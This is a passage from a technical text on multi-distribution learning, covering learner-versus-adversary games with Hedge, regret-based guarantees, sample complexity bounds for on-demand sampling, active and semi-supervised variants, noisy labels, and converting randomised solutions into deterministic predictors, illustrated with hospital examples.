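For example, suppose the adversary uses Hedge with a step size of 1 on the table of three hypotheses. In each round, the learner sees the weights and plays a *best response*, the hypothesis with the lowest weighted average loss. If two hypotheses tie, it plays the one listed first.

| Round | Weights on objectives 1 and 2 | Weighted average for h1, h2, h3 | Learner plays | Total losses so far |
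|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | h1 | 0, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.39, 0.21, 0.40 | h2 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | h1 | 0.6, 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.39, 0.21, 0.40 | h2 | 1.2, 1.2 |

After round 1, the total loss on objective 2 is 0.6, so its weight becomes e^0.6 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 0.65. The learner switches to h2, which makes the total losses equal, and the cycle starts again. The learner never plays h3 because it wouldn't choose h3 under any weighting.

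The output is a random choice among the four hypotheses played, so it is h1 half the time and h2 half the time. Its expected loss is 0.3 on both objectives, which is the value of the game. The learner's hypothesis had a worst-case loss of 0.6 in every round, so randomizing over the rounds halves the worst-case expected loss.

The weights don't settle either. Over the four rounds they average about 0.43 and 0.57, and the lowest weighted average loss under those weights is 0.256. So even without knowing V, we can tell that it lies between 0.256 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.1 the learner makes the same moves, but the weights stay closer to one half and the lower bound rises to 0.296.

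Guo and colleagues proved that such cycles are typical when one player uses Hedge with a small step size and the other best-responds. Their theorem covers games with rational payoffs, the same number of options for each player, and a unique equilibrium that uses every option, and it also requires a technical condition on the payoffs. In these games, play eventually repeats exactly, and the best-responding player's average strategy over one cycle is an exact equilibrium strategy.

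### When both players have no regret, the average is a solution

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if both players have low regret, the average of the learner's play is a randomised solution. They need only a weak form of regret for the learner, which compares its total loss with T·OPT instead of the total loss of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. Ordinary low regret is enough to guarantee low regret in this weaker sense, because a min-max hypothesis loses at most OPT in any round, so the best hypothesis in hindsight has a total loss of at most T·OPT.

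Suppose the learner's total loss is at most T·(OPT + epsilon) and the adversary's regret is at most T·epsilon. Let p be the mixture that picks one of the T rounds at random and then uses the learner's play from that round. For every objective i,

L_i(p) = average over t of L_i(p_t)
≤ average over t of L(p_t, w_t) + epsilon (the adversary has low regret)
≤ OPT + 2·epsilon (the learner has low regret).

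So p is a 2·epsilon-optimal randomised solution.

The four-round game is a special case in which the learner best-responds to the weights in every round. Such a learner does at least as well as any fixed hypothesis, so its regret is never positive. Only the adversary's regret then adds to the error, and the 6,300 rounds computed above give a mixture within 0.05 of the optimum for 50 objectives.

This case also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem, similar to Freund and Schapire's. The worst-case expected loss of p is at most the average over rounds of min over h of L(h, w_t), plus the adversary's regret per round. An average of minimums is at most the minimum of the average, so the first term is at most the lowest weighted loss that any h achieves under the average weights, which is at most the right side of the theorem. The regret per round goes to zero as T grows, so the left side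 can't exceed the right. The proof uses the number of objectives but not the size of H.

Training rarely finds an exact best response. In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017), Chen, Lucier and colleagues assumed only that the learner gets within a factor alpha of the lowest weighted average. The mixture's largest expected loss is then at most alpha·OPT + √(2 ln k / T). For example, if training always gets within 10% of the lowest weighted average, the mixture's largest expected loss is within 10% of OPT, apart from a term that vanishes with more rounds. Nobody can guarantee such a factor for neural networks, so Chen and colleagues assume that ordinary training achieves one. They also proved that finding a good single member of H can be NP-hard even if the learner minimises every weighted average exactly, so it isn't surprising that this game returns a mixture.

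If the losses are known exactly, a variant called *optimistic Hedge* takes far fewer rounds. It counts the most recent round's losses twice, on the guess that the next round's losses will be similar. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) gives a bound of 2(ln m + ln k) + 1 on the sum of the two players' regrets when both use it, where m is the number of hypotheses and k is the number of objectives. The bound holds for any number of rounds.

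For 1,000 hypotheses and 50 objectives, about 450 rounds then bring the mixture within 0.05 of V. For plain Hedge, the bound proved above for each player gives about 34,000 rounds. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) shows that when both players have the same number of options, no pair of deterministic algorithms can converge faster than the first method by more than a constant factor.

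These results assume that each player sees exact expected losses. When the players estimate losses from samples, fewer rounds reduce computation but not necessarily the number of examples needed, because detecting a difference of epsilon between two losses can still take about 1/epsilon^2 examples.

### When the adversary best-responds, one round is a solution

Now let the learner move first in each round. The adversary sees p_t and puts its weight on an objective whose loss is within epsilon of the largest. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the learner's play in at least one round is then a solution, with no averaging. Suppose again that the learner's total loss is at most T·(OPT + epsilon). Then

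average over t of [ max over i of L_i(p_t) ]
≤ average over t of L(p_t, w_t) + epsilon (the adversary best-responds)
≤ OPT + 2·epsilon (the learner has low regret).

At least one term of an average is no larger than the average, so in some round t the largest loss of p_t is at most OPT + 2·epsilon.

With two no-regret players, we can only bound each objective's loss averaged over the rounds. If the adversary best-responds instead, we can bound the average of the worst-case losses in each round. This stronger bound rules out what happened in the four-round game, where every objective's average loss was low but the worst-case loss was high in every round.

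However, the good round is a deterministic solution only if the learner's algorithm outputs a fixed function in each round. If the learner uses Hedge on H, then p_t is a mixture of hypotheses. In the table, Hedge starts with a probability of one third on each hypothesis. This mixture has an expected loss of 0.333 on both objectives, which is already below OPT, so the first round counts as a solution. But a single hypothesis drawn from the mixture is h1 or h2 with probability two thirds, and each of those has a worst-case loss of 0.6.

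Drawing one hypothesis per round and showing it to the adversary doesn't help either, because Hedge's guarantee for a drawn hypothesis assumes that the adversary chooses before seeing the draw.

A learner that plays a deterministic function in each round may have high regret. For example, the learner might always play the hypothesis with the lowest total loss against the adversary's past choices. In the table, it starts with h1, and the adversary picks objective 2. The learner then switches to h2, the adversary picks objective 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The learner has a loss of 0.6 in every round, 0.2 more than OPT, and never plays h3.

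The weak form of regret matters here because a learner playing fixed functions may be unable to achieve low ordinary regret. If H contained only h1 and h2, such a learner would lose 0.6 in every round against a best-responding adversary, while one of the two hypotheses would have averaged a loss of at most 0.3 against the adversary's same choices. The learner's weak regret would still be zero, because OPT would also be 0.6.

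The learner can achieve low regret with fixed functions when the losses are convex in something it can adjust gradually. In the length-of-stay example, the learner forecasts 2 + a days for every patient, the losses are a^2 and (1 − a)^2 + 0.2, and OPT is 0.36 at a = 0.6. Suppose the learner starts at a = 0 and the adversary always picks the larger loss. After each round, the learner moves a by 0.1 times the slope of the chosen loss, in the direction that lowers that loss.

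| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Worst-case loss | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Each round produces a fixed forecast. Round 5 is close to optimal and the two rounds after it are worse, so the learner can't just keep the last forecast. For calibration problems, Haghtalab and colleagues found a learner that outputs fixed functions and needs no data.

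### Finding the good round

The proof doesn't identify the good round, so we find one by testing on new examples. We draw N examples from each distribution, estimate the loss of every p_t on every objective, and keep the p_t with the lowest estimated worst-case loss. If every estimate is within epsilon of the true loss, the worst-case loss of the chosen p_t is at most 2·epsilon higher than that of the best one, because the estimate can be up to epsilon too low for the chosen p_t and up to epsilon too high for the best one.

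A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the probability that a single estimate is off by epsilon or more at no more than 2·exp(−2·N·epsilon^2). There are T·k estimates, so all of them are accurate with probability at least 1 − delta if

N ≥ ln(2·T·k / delta) / (2·epsilon^2).

With T = 1,000, k = 50 and both tolerances at 0.05, this is about 2,900 examples from each distribution. Ten times as many rounds would raise the number only to about 3,400. The examples must be new, because the learner may have fitted the ones it trained on. Testing doesn't help in the four-round game, because none of its rounds is good.

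### When the learner moves second, the game works online

In the online version of the problem, the environment picks a new data distribution each round after seeing the learner's choice, and the benchmark is the max-min value.

Here the adversary controls only the weights on the losses, which it sets with Hedge. The learner sees the weights and plays a *distribution-free best response*, a choice whose weighted loss is low for every possible case. The environment then reveals its distribution.

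If the adversary's regret is at most T·epsilon, the learner's largest average loss is at most its average weighted loss plus epsilon. In each round, the learner's response keeps the weighted loss at most epsilon above the highest value the environment could force if it had to reveal its distribution first. That value is at most the max-min benchmark, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value being averaged. The learner's largest average loss is therefore at most 2·epsilon above the benchmark, whatever the environment does.

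This argument requires the learner to have a good response before it knows the distribution. Lee and colleagues get one by applying the minimax theorem inside each round. They apply it to a weighted sum of the losses with fixed weights, because taking the maximum of the losses would destroy the concavity the theorem requires in the environment's choice. For this sum, the learner can do as well by moving before the environment as by moving after it.

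In the rain example from earlier, if past forecasts have been too low overall, Hedge gives more weight to the loss that penalises low forecasts. The best response is then to forecast 100%, which makes the weighted loss zero or negative whether or not it rains. If past forecasts have been too high, the best response is 0%. The total error stays within 1 of zero, so the average bias after T days is again at most 1/T. However, a forecaster that only ever predicts 0% or 100% is of little use for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and ruling it out takes more objectives.

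### Output and data

| Learner | Adversary | Output | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | No-regret | Average of all rounds, a randomised solution | A few new examples per round |
| No-regret | Best-responds | One round, deterministic if the learner plays fixed functions | Enough to find the worst objective in every round |
| Distribution-free best response | No-regret | A new choice in every round, for online problems | None to compute the learner's choice |

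Two no-regret players need little data because both can work with rough estimates. For a problem with one distribution, Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard result that using the losses on one new example per round, instead of the expected losses, adds an error of order √(T ln(k/delta)) to Hedge's regret. This error is about the same size as Hedge's regret bound.

With k distributions, the two players need different numbers of examples per round. As Haghtalab and colleagues explain in *On-Demand Sampling*, one example drawn from the mixture of distributions given by the current weights gives the learner an unbiased estimate of the loss of every hypothesis in H on that mixture. The adversary has to compare the current hypothesis's loss across all k distributions, which takes an example from each. These examples don't depend on the current weights or hypothesis, so the adversary can reuse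 them in later rounds. It can instead sample from a single distribution per round and play more rounds.

A best response needs an accurate estimate, which takes about 1/epsilon^2 examples. If a player draws new examples in each of about 1/epsilon^2 rounds, the total is about 1/epsilon^4. Reusing examples is risky because later choices depend on what the player learned from the same examples in earlier rounds. Methods for *adaptive data analysis* limit this risk, usually by adding noise to the estimates. With these methods, the total for T best responses grows with √T instead of T, which for 6,300 rounds is a factor of about 80 instead of 6,300. With T near 1/epsilon^2, the total is about 1/epsilon^3, the rate that Balakrishnan and colleagues reached for the deterministic version of their predictor.

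The learner's regret is also harder to control when H is infinite. Awasthi and colleagues show that a fixed sequence of k distributions can force an average regret of order √(d·k/N) on a learner with N examples in total, where d is the VC dimension. Keeping this regret below epsilon takes about d·k/epsilon^2 examples, no fewer than training a separate predictor for each distribution. A method that needs fewer examples therefore can't bound each player's regret separately, and has to use the fact that the adversary's weights follow a known rule.

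The last round of a game between two no-regret players often does well in experiments, although no theorem guarantees this. Haghtalab and colleagues compared six algorithms on three datasets (incomes, bank marketing and varieties of dry bean), with calibration errors within groups as the objectives. On the income data, the last round's error on new cases was about 0.03 with two no-regret players and between 0.047 and 0.083 with a best-responding adversary. Three of the four algorithms with a best-responding adversary had no measurable error on the training data, which suggests overfitting. Haghtalab and colleagues think the steadier weights of a no-regret adversary may help prevent overfitting.

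The advantage was less clear on the other datasets. On the bank data, an optimistic Hedge learner against a best-responding adversary had the lowest error, 0.018, while two optimistic Hedge players reached 0.020.

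## How much data a worst-case guarantee needs

The game in the last section can run for as many rounds as computing time allows, but examples are usually harder to get. The number of examples a learner needs depends heavily on whether it can choose which population to sample next as it learns.

### Fixed datasets and on-demand sampling

The simplest method draws the same number of examples from each of the k distributions and returns the hypothesis in H whose highest average loss across the k samples is lowest. If every hypothesis's average loss on each sample is within epsilon/2 of its expected loss, the returned hypothesis has a worst-case loss of at most OPT + epsilon. For a class of VC dimension d, this takes about d/epsilon^2 examples per distribution, or d·k/epsilon^2 in total. Awasthi and colleagues note that a learner using a dataset collected in advance needs this many examples in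 general.

With *on-demand sampling*, the learner uses the examples it has already seen to choose which distribution to draw from next. About (d + k)/epsilon^2 examples are enough for a randomised solution. With d = 100, k = 50 and epsilon = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, on-demand sampling needs 60,000 examples, compared with 2,000,000 for a fixed dataset and 40,000 for learning a single distribution.

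Suppose 49 of 50 hospitals are easy and one is hard, but nobody knows which. A fixed plan has to collect 40,000 examples from every hospital, because any of them could be the hard one. A learner that samples on demand can test a simple predictor on 400 patients from each hospital, which takes 20,000 examples, and then draw 40,000 from the hospital where the predictor does badly. The hospitals can't all be hard in unrelated ways, because a class of predictors that could fit any labels for 100 patients at all 50 hospitals at once would have a VC dimension of at least 5,000.

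### Dropping distributions that pass a test

The realisable case shows how on-demand sampling saves data. In each round of Blum and colleagues' algorithm for personalised predictors, outlined earlier, the learner trains a hypothesis on about d/epsilon pooled examples, tests it at each remaining hospital and drops the hospitals that pass. Training guarantees an average error of at most epsilon/4 across the remaining hospitals. Since no error is negative, at most half of them can have an error above epsilon/2, so at least half pass. The test only has to pass hospitals where the error is at most epsilon/2 and fail those where it is above epsilon, which takes about 1/epsilon examples, as with the two coins that rarely land heads.

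Starting from 50 hospitals, at most 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0 remain after successive rounds, so six rounds are enough. The algorithm runs at most 50 + 25 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 97 tests. At epsilon = 0.05 and d = 100, it needs 12,000 examples for training and about 1,900 for testing, ignoring constants and logarithms. Training a separate predictor for each hospital would take 100,000 examples.

Blum and colleagues measured the *overhead*, the total number of examples needed divided by the number a single hospital would need. With their algorithms, the overhead for k hospitals grows as ln k when each hospital can have its own predictor and as (ln k)^2 when all of them share one. They also proved that an overhead of order ln k is sometimes unavoidable. Awasthi and colleagues list later algorithms that removed the extra factor of ln k for a shared predictor.

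### Why the agnostic case was harder

The proof that half the hospitals pass fails when no hypothesis is perfect. Suppose OPT is 0.3 and epsilon is 0.01. Training on the pooled data guarantees an average loss of at most 0.31, and a hospital passes if its loss is at most 0.32. But the hypothesis could have a loss of 0.321 at 48 of the 50 hospitals and 0 at the other two, for an average of 0.308. Only two hospitals would then pass. Low losses at a few hospitals can offset losses slightly above the threshold at all the others, which can't happen when OPT is zero.

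The majority vote's guarantee fails too. By the earlier argument, the vote's error is at most six times the error of a reliable hypothesis. This keeps the vote's error below epsilon when a reliable hypothesis has error epsilon/6, but when that error is 0.3 the bound is 1.8, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Researchers therefore turned to the game between a learner and an adversary. For a finite class of |H| hypotheses, Haghtalab and colleagues showed in *On-Demand Sampling* that about (ln|H| + k·ln k)/epsilon^2 examples are enough. By 2023 there were two ways to extend this to infinite classes.

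The first way replaces H with a finite set. The learner draws about d/epsilon examples from each distribution and keeps one hypothesis for each way that H can label them. This adds d·k/epsilon examples to the total. The second way trains on new examples in every round. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023), the full version of Awasthi and colleagues' paper, uses this method. Its algorithm draws examples from the current mixture, finds the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on them, and then draws more examples from every distribution to update the adversary's weights. Each of the roughly 1/epsilon^2 rounds uses about d/epsilon^2 new training examples, so the total includes a term of d/epsilon^4.

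| Method | Examples needed | With d = 100, k = 50, epsilon = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | d·k/epsilon^2 | 2,000,000 |
| Game with new examples every round | d/epsilon^4 + k/epsilon^2 | 16,020,000 |
| Finite set of hypotheses, then game | (d + k)/epsilon^2 + d·k/epsilon | 160,000 |
| Known lower bound | (d + k)/epsilon^2 | 60,000 |

In this case, drawing new examples every round is worse than using a fixed dataset. Reducing H to a finite set does much better, and its extra term is no longer the larger term once epsilon is below 0.03. But no method matched the lower bound for every d, k and epsilon.

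Awasthi and colleagues posed this gap as an open problem at the 2023 Conference on Learning Theory. Bounding each player's regret separately can't close it, because some sequences of k distributions force the learner's regret to be high. Such a sequence can present the distributions one at a time, each with new kinds of cases that the earlier examples don't help with, even if one rule is best for every distribution. An adversary that uses Hedge doesn't produce such sequences, because its weights change gradually.

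### Reusing examples

Two papers solved the problem in December 2023. The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* pairs a best-responding learner with an adversary that uses Hedge, but it reuses all of the learner's training examples in every round.

The proof avoids the risk of reusing examples, described earlier, by using one dataset that gives accurate loss estimates for every hypothesis and every weighting at the same time. Suppose the dataset has n_i examples from distribution i. The estimate of a weighted average loss multiplies the average loss on each distribution's examples by w_i and adds the results, so its variance is at most the sum of w_i^2/n_i. If every n_i is at least M·w_i, the variance is at most the sum of w_i/M, which is 1/M. An M of about (d + k)/epsilon^2 is enough to make all the estimates accurate. The d is needed because the estimates must hold for every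 hypothesis in H, and the k because they must hold for every weighting of the k distributions.

The learner therefore needs examples from each distribution in proportion to its highest weight so far, for a total of M times the sum of the k peak weights. If the adversary put all its weight on each distribution in turn, this sum would be k, and the learner would need even more examples than in a fixed dataset. The hardest part of the proof shows that the sum grows only as a power of a logarithm.

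The game lasts about ln k/epsilon^2 rounds. With a step size near epsilon, Hedge could double a weight in about 1/epsilon rounds if the same distribution had a high loss every round. But the learner retrains against the current weights, so a distribution's loss tends to fall as its weight rises. In the four-round game, for instance, the weights moved back and forth. The proof shows that a rise from about 1/8 to 1/4 takes on the order of 1/epsilon^2 rounds. At most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, so the game is long enough for only about 8·ln k such rises, up to a constant factor, and few distributions ever reach a weight of 1/4.

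Smaller weights need a more careful argument, which groups distributions whose weights rise at the same time. It shows that about 1/p distributions have a peak weight near p, so together they add roughly a constant to the sum. Halving p repeatedly from 1 down to 1/k gives about log k levels.

The logarithmic factors in this result are large. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) bounds the sum of peaks by a constant times the eighth power of log(k/(epsilon·delta)). For k = 50 and tolerances of 0.05, that power is about 90 million, although the sum of 50 peaks can't exceed 50. Even ignoring the constant, the bound is lower than the trivial limit of k only when k is in the trillions. The true sum is probably much smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that 60,000 examples would be enough for 50 hospitals.

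### Using fewer rounds

*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) gets almost the same rate by reducing the number of rounds. Hedge needs fewer rounds when the *width*, the gap between the highest and lowest losses the adversary receives in a round, is smaller. If the width is B instead of 1, about B^2·ln k/epsilon^2 rounds are enough.

Peng starts from an algorithm that needs about (d + k)/epsilon^4 examples, or only (d + k)/epsilon^2 at the coarser tolerance √epsilon. Peng runs this coarse version in every round of a larger game to get a hypothesis whose loss is at most OPT + √epsilon on every distribution. The adversary then treats any loss below OPT − √epsilon as equal to OPT − √epsilon, so the losses span a width of at most 2√epsilon. The game therefore needs only about 1/epsilon rounds, and the total falls to (d + k)/epsilon^3 examples.

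The improved algorithm can replace the coarse one inside each round, which gives an even better algorithm. If one version needs (d + k)/epsilon^a examples, the exponent for the next is 4 − 4/a. Starting from 4, repeating the replacement gives exponents of 3, 8/3, 5/2, 12/5 and so on, approaching 2.

However, raising the low losses can push a hypothesis's weighted average loss from below OPT to well above it. Suppose OPT is 0.5 and epsilon is 0.01, and a hypothesis has a loss of 0 on distributions with 20% of the weight and 0.6 on the rest. Its weighted average loss is 0.48, but raising the zeros to 0.4 increases it to 0.56. To prevent this, Peng first discards every hypothesis whose loss is noticeably above OPT on any group of distributions with at least half of the total weight. This removes the hypothesis in the example, because its loss is 0.6 on a group with 80% of the weight.

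Raising the low losses is safe for the hypotheses that remain. If the half of the weight with the highest losses contains no raised loss, its average is at most about OPT, and so is the overall average, because the other half has no higher losses. Otherwise, more than half of the weight has a loss of 0.4 after raising and the rest has at most 0.6, so the overall average is at most 0.5.

Peng's rate has an extra factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of k/epsilon. Peng's algorithm also has to check every group of distributions, which takes time exponential in k. The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* only has to minimise weighted averages, so it is more practical. Both return randomised solutions, and a learner that must return one member of H can still need about d·k/epsilon^2 examples.

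The realisable and agnostic rates are the two extremes of one formula. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) used a larger step size and a sharper analysis of the same algorithm to show that about (d + k)·(OPT + epsilon)/epsilon^2 examples are enough. In the running example, this is 3,000 when OPT is 0, 6,000 when OPT is 0.05, and 33,000 when OPT is 0.5.

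### How many times the learner has to go back for data

On-demand sampling can be slow. If each round means asking hospitals for more records, hundreds of rounds would be hard to carry out. The algorithm in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* takes about (ln k)/epsilon^2 rounds, which is nearly 1,600 in the running example.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao worked out how much data a learner can save with only a few rounds of sampling. In the realisable case with r rounds, their algorithm needs about (d·k^(2/r) + k)/epsilon examples. Each round trains a hypothesis on the current mixture and tests it on every distribution. The algorithm then raises the weights of the distributions on which the hypothesis failed and lowers the others, without dropping any. The final predictor is a majority vote of the hypotheses. With d = 100, k = 50 and epsilon = 0.05, one round of sampling takes about 100,000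 examples, and four rounds take about 15,000. A more complicated version achieves the four-round rate in three rounds.

They also proved that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as k^(1/r), apart from smaller factors. The proof uses distributions of unequal difficulty, where examples from one reveal nothing about another. Suppose there are 100 hospitals. One needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each, and the other 89 need 10 each, but nobody knows which is which. Three rounds are enough to find out cheaply:

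- Draw 10 examples from every hospital, 1,000 in all, which finishes 89 of them.
- Draw 100 from each of the 11 that remain, which finishes ten more and takes 1,100 examples.
- Draw 1,000 from the last one.

The total is 3,100 examples. With two rounds, the learner has to skip a step. It can draw 100 examples from every hospital and then 1,000 from the hardest, for 11,000, or 10 from every hospital and then 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, for 12,000. With one round, it has to draw 1,000 from every hospital, or 100,000 in all.

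In the agnostic case, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reduced the number of rounds to about √k, again up to logarithms, while keeping the number of examples at the same order. Their algorithm runs the same game but collects more examples than it currently needs, so it only has to collect more when the weights have risen substantially. The number of rounds no longer grows as a power of 1/epsilon. They don't know whether the number of rounds can be made to grow only logarithmically. They showed that this would need a different kind of algorithm from most existing ones, which use their examples only to minimise weighted averages and estimate losses. Peng's method, which also uses examples to discard hypotheses, might be one way around this.

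### When labels are the expensive part

A hospital may have millions of scans but few that a specialist has labelled. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which unlabelled cases to have labelled, and only the labels count towards the data it needs. When there is a single distribution and some hypothesis makes no errors on it, the learner needs labels only for cases on which the hypotheses that fit the labels so far disagree. For example, if an alarm's cut-off is known to lie between 2 and 3, a patient with a reading of 5 needs no label.

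Zhang and Zhou showed that when epsilon is at least 100 times OPT, about theta·(d + k)·ln(1/epsilon) labels are enough for k distributions. Theta, the *disagreement coefficient*, measures how much of the population still gets conflicting predictions from hypotheses close to the best one. For cut-offs on a single reading, it is at most 2. With theta = 2 and the running values of d, k and epsilon, the formula gives about 900 labels, compared with 3,000 examples for ordinary realisable learning.

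When OPT is large compared with epsilon, the learner also needs labels for cases on which all the remaining hypotheses agree. Suppose H contains only h1 and h2. At hospital 1, h1 is always right and h2 is wrong for 10% of patients. At hospital 2, they disagree on 5% of patients, and h2 is right on all of them. They agree on everyone else there, but are both wrong for a fraction b of the hospital's patients. The worst-case loss is then 0.05 + b for h1, and 0.10 for h2 as long as b is at most 0.10. If b is 0.02, h1 is better, and if b is 0.08, h2 is better. With one distribution, b would add equally to both losses and not affect the choice.

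Estimating b takes about OPT/epsilon^2 labels per distribution, which adds about k·OPT/epsilon^2 to the total for k distributions. Zhang and Zhou proved that proper learners can't avoid this term when OPT is at least 8·epsilon, and they conjecture the same for improper learners.

*Semi-supervised learning* also uses unlabelled cases, but the learner doesn't choose which ones to label. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) ask whether unlabelled cases help when objectives compete. They assume that a simple class of VC dimension d_H contains the best predictor for each objective, but that good compromises exist only in a richer class of VC dimension d_G. The learner has to find a good compromise for every weighting of the excess losses, which is harder than finding one min-max solution.

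With the zero-one loss, the learner still needs on the order of k·d_G/epsilon^2 labels when it has unlabelled cases, even if it already knows the best classifier for each objective and the exact distribution of inputs. Suppose patients with identical records develop sepsis 70% of the time at one hospital and 40% at another. The best answer is yes at the first hospital and no at the second. If both hospitals must get the same answer and count equally, yes is wrong for 45% of patients on average and no for 55%, so yes is better. If the second hospital's rate were 20%, the best answer for each hospital would be the same as before, but no would be the better shared answer, so the learner can't choose the shared answer just by knowing the best answer for each hospital.

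The squared loss and cross-entropy don't have this problem, because the best prediction under them is the probability itself. If we know that the rates are 70% and 40%, we can calculate the excess loss of any compromise. Wegel and colleagues' method first trains a simple model for each objective on the labelled data, then uses these models to label the unlabelled cases, and finally trains the richer model on the result. The unlabelled cases show how common each kind of record is at each hospital, and therefore which hospital's loss matters more for that record.

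This takes about k·d_G/epsilon^2 unlabelled cases and k·d_H/epsilon^4 labelled ones. The number of labels no longer depends on the richer class, but it grows faster as epsilon shrinks. By these bounds, at epsilon = 0.05 this saves labels only if d_G is more than 400 times d_H. Wegel and colleagues prove better rates for weighted averages under extra assumptions about the shapes of the losses and classes.

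### Noisy labels and the cost of checking

With one distribution, about d/epsilon examples are enough even if some labels are wrong at random, as long as the best possible rule lies in H and the noise stays below one half. In both the realisable and agnostic cases, going from one distribution to k only adds a term in k to the number of examples needed, so we might expect about (d + k)/epsilon to be enough for k distributions with this kind of noise.

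Hanashiro and colleagues proved that this is impossible. They assume that one rule in H is the best possible for all k distributions, and they let the learner output a separate classifier for each. Even so, if each label is wrong with probability 1/4, the number of examples needed is, up to logarithms,

d/epsilon + k·min(1/epsilon^2, d/epsilon).

For d = 100 and k = 50, these formulas give:

| Rate | epsilon = 0.05 | epsilon = 0.005 |
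|---|---|---|
| (d + k)/epsilon, the rate we might expect | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| d/epsilon + k·min(1/epsilon^2, d/epsilon) | 22,000 | 1,020,000 |
| d·k/epsilon, learning each distribution separately | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

When epsilon is below 1/d, sharing data between the distributions gives no real saving.

The extra examples are needed for testing. Hanashiro and colleagues use the elimination algorithm again. The shared best rule has the lowest possible error on every distribution, so excess errors are never negative, and the proof that half the distributions pass still works with excess errors in place of errors. But the test now has to distinguish an error rate of, say, 25% from one of 25% plus epsilon, which takes about 1/epsilon^2 examples, as with the coins near 50%. Alternatively, the algorithm can learn a good classifier for that distribution from about d/epsilon examples and compare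 the candidate with it on about 1/epsilon new ones. The comparison needs so few because a wrong label counts equally against both classifiers wherever they agree. For each distribution, the algorithm uses the method that takes fewer examples.

The tests need fewer examples when the labels are less noisy. If the target error is eta, the highest of the k best-possible error rates, and the noise stays well below one half, the algorithm needs about d/epsilon + k·(eta + epsilon)/epsilon^2 examples. This matches the fast rate when eta is no larger than epsilon. The algorithm doesn't need eta in advance, because it starts with a guess of 0 and raises it by epsilon/2 at a time until half of the remaining distributions pass.

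To show that no algorithm can avoid using examples for testing, Hanashiro and colleagues first consider one hospital. Suppose d = 10 and epsilon = 0.01. One common type of patient record covers 80% of patients, and 100 rare types cover 0.2% each. Either every type has a 25% chance of sepsis, or ten of the rare types have a 75% chance and the rest have 25%. A classifier that always predicts no sepsis has an error rate of 25% in the first case and 26% in the second. Telling the cases apart by the overall error rate takes about 1/epsilon^2 = 10,000 examples. Telling them apart by finding the unusual types takes about d/epsilon = 1,000 examples, which include about 200 patients with rare types, or two per type. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that any test needs at least the smaller of these two numbers of examples, up to a constant factor.

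Suppose there are k such hospitals with no record types in common, and at most one of them has unusual types. The rule that is best everywhere then predicts yes for at most ten types, all at one hospital, so H can still have VC dimension 10. Examples from one hospital provide little information about the others, so the learner has to run the full test at each of them. We can run these tests with any algorithm that learns a good classifier for every hospital, by comparing its classifiers with the one that always predicts no. The comparison takes only about k/epsilon more examples, so the learning algorithm needs about as many examples as the tests do.

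As stated, the theorem requires both d and 1/epsilon to be at least 40 million. The figures in the table apply the formula far outside the range where the lower bound is proved.

Competing with each distribution's own best error rate takes even more examples when those rates are unknown. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that at least about k·√d/epsilon examples are necessary, in addition to the earlier terms. In their construction, a fraction epsilon of each hospital's patients is spread over d rare types. Either all of these types have the same 46.5% chance of sepsis, or some have a chance above 50% and others a lower one, with the same average. The learner can't distinguish these cases from one patient of each type, so it has to see more than one patient of the same type. As with shared birthdays in a group of people, this takes about √d rare patients, and so about √d/epsilon patients from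 each hospital.

The √d·k/epsilon term matters when d is large. With k = 50 and epsilon = 0.05, it is 10,000 samples for d = 100 but 100,000 for d = 10,000, where testing against a known error rate would take only 20,000. Learning each distribution separately takes about d·k/epsilon samples, so the number needed could be as high as that. Nobody has found whether it grows with √d, d, or something in between.

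These lower bounds also apply to a single shared predictor, because a learner allowed a separate classifier for each distribution could use the shared predictor for all of them. Hanashiro and colleagues leave open whether one shared predictor can match the rates that their algorithms reach with separate classifiers.

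## Turning a randomised solution into a deterministic one

The game between a learner and an adversary usually produces a mixture of hypotheses, but most hospitals would want one fixed function. Converting the mixture requires nothing extra for some losses, but for yes-or-no decisions it can take far more data or computing time, depending largely on whether the same record would be labelled the same way in every population.

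### Averaging the predictions

As mentioned earlier, averaging the forecasts is never worse than picking one at random if the loss is convex in the prediction. The reason is *Jensen's inequality*, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of that function's values. If the mixture picks one of T predictors f_1, ..., f_T with equal probability, and f outputs the average of their predictions, every case (x, y) satisfies

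loss(f(x), y) ≤ average over t of loss(f_t(x), y).

The inequality holds for each case separately, so it also holds on average over any population, even if the objectives use different convex losses. The conversion takes no extra data.

With squared loss, replacing random forecasts with their average lowers the expected loss by the variance of the forecasts. If a model forecasts 20% or 40% with equal probability for patients whose true risk is 30%, its expected loss is 0.22. Always forecasting 30% gives 0.21.

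The average is often outside H. Linear regression is an exception, because an average of linear functions is linear, so the learner can average the coefficients and return a member of H. An average of logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression, so the hospital has to store all T models and run each one for every patient.

### Majority votes

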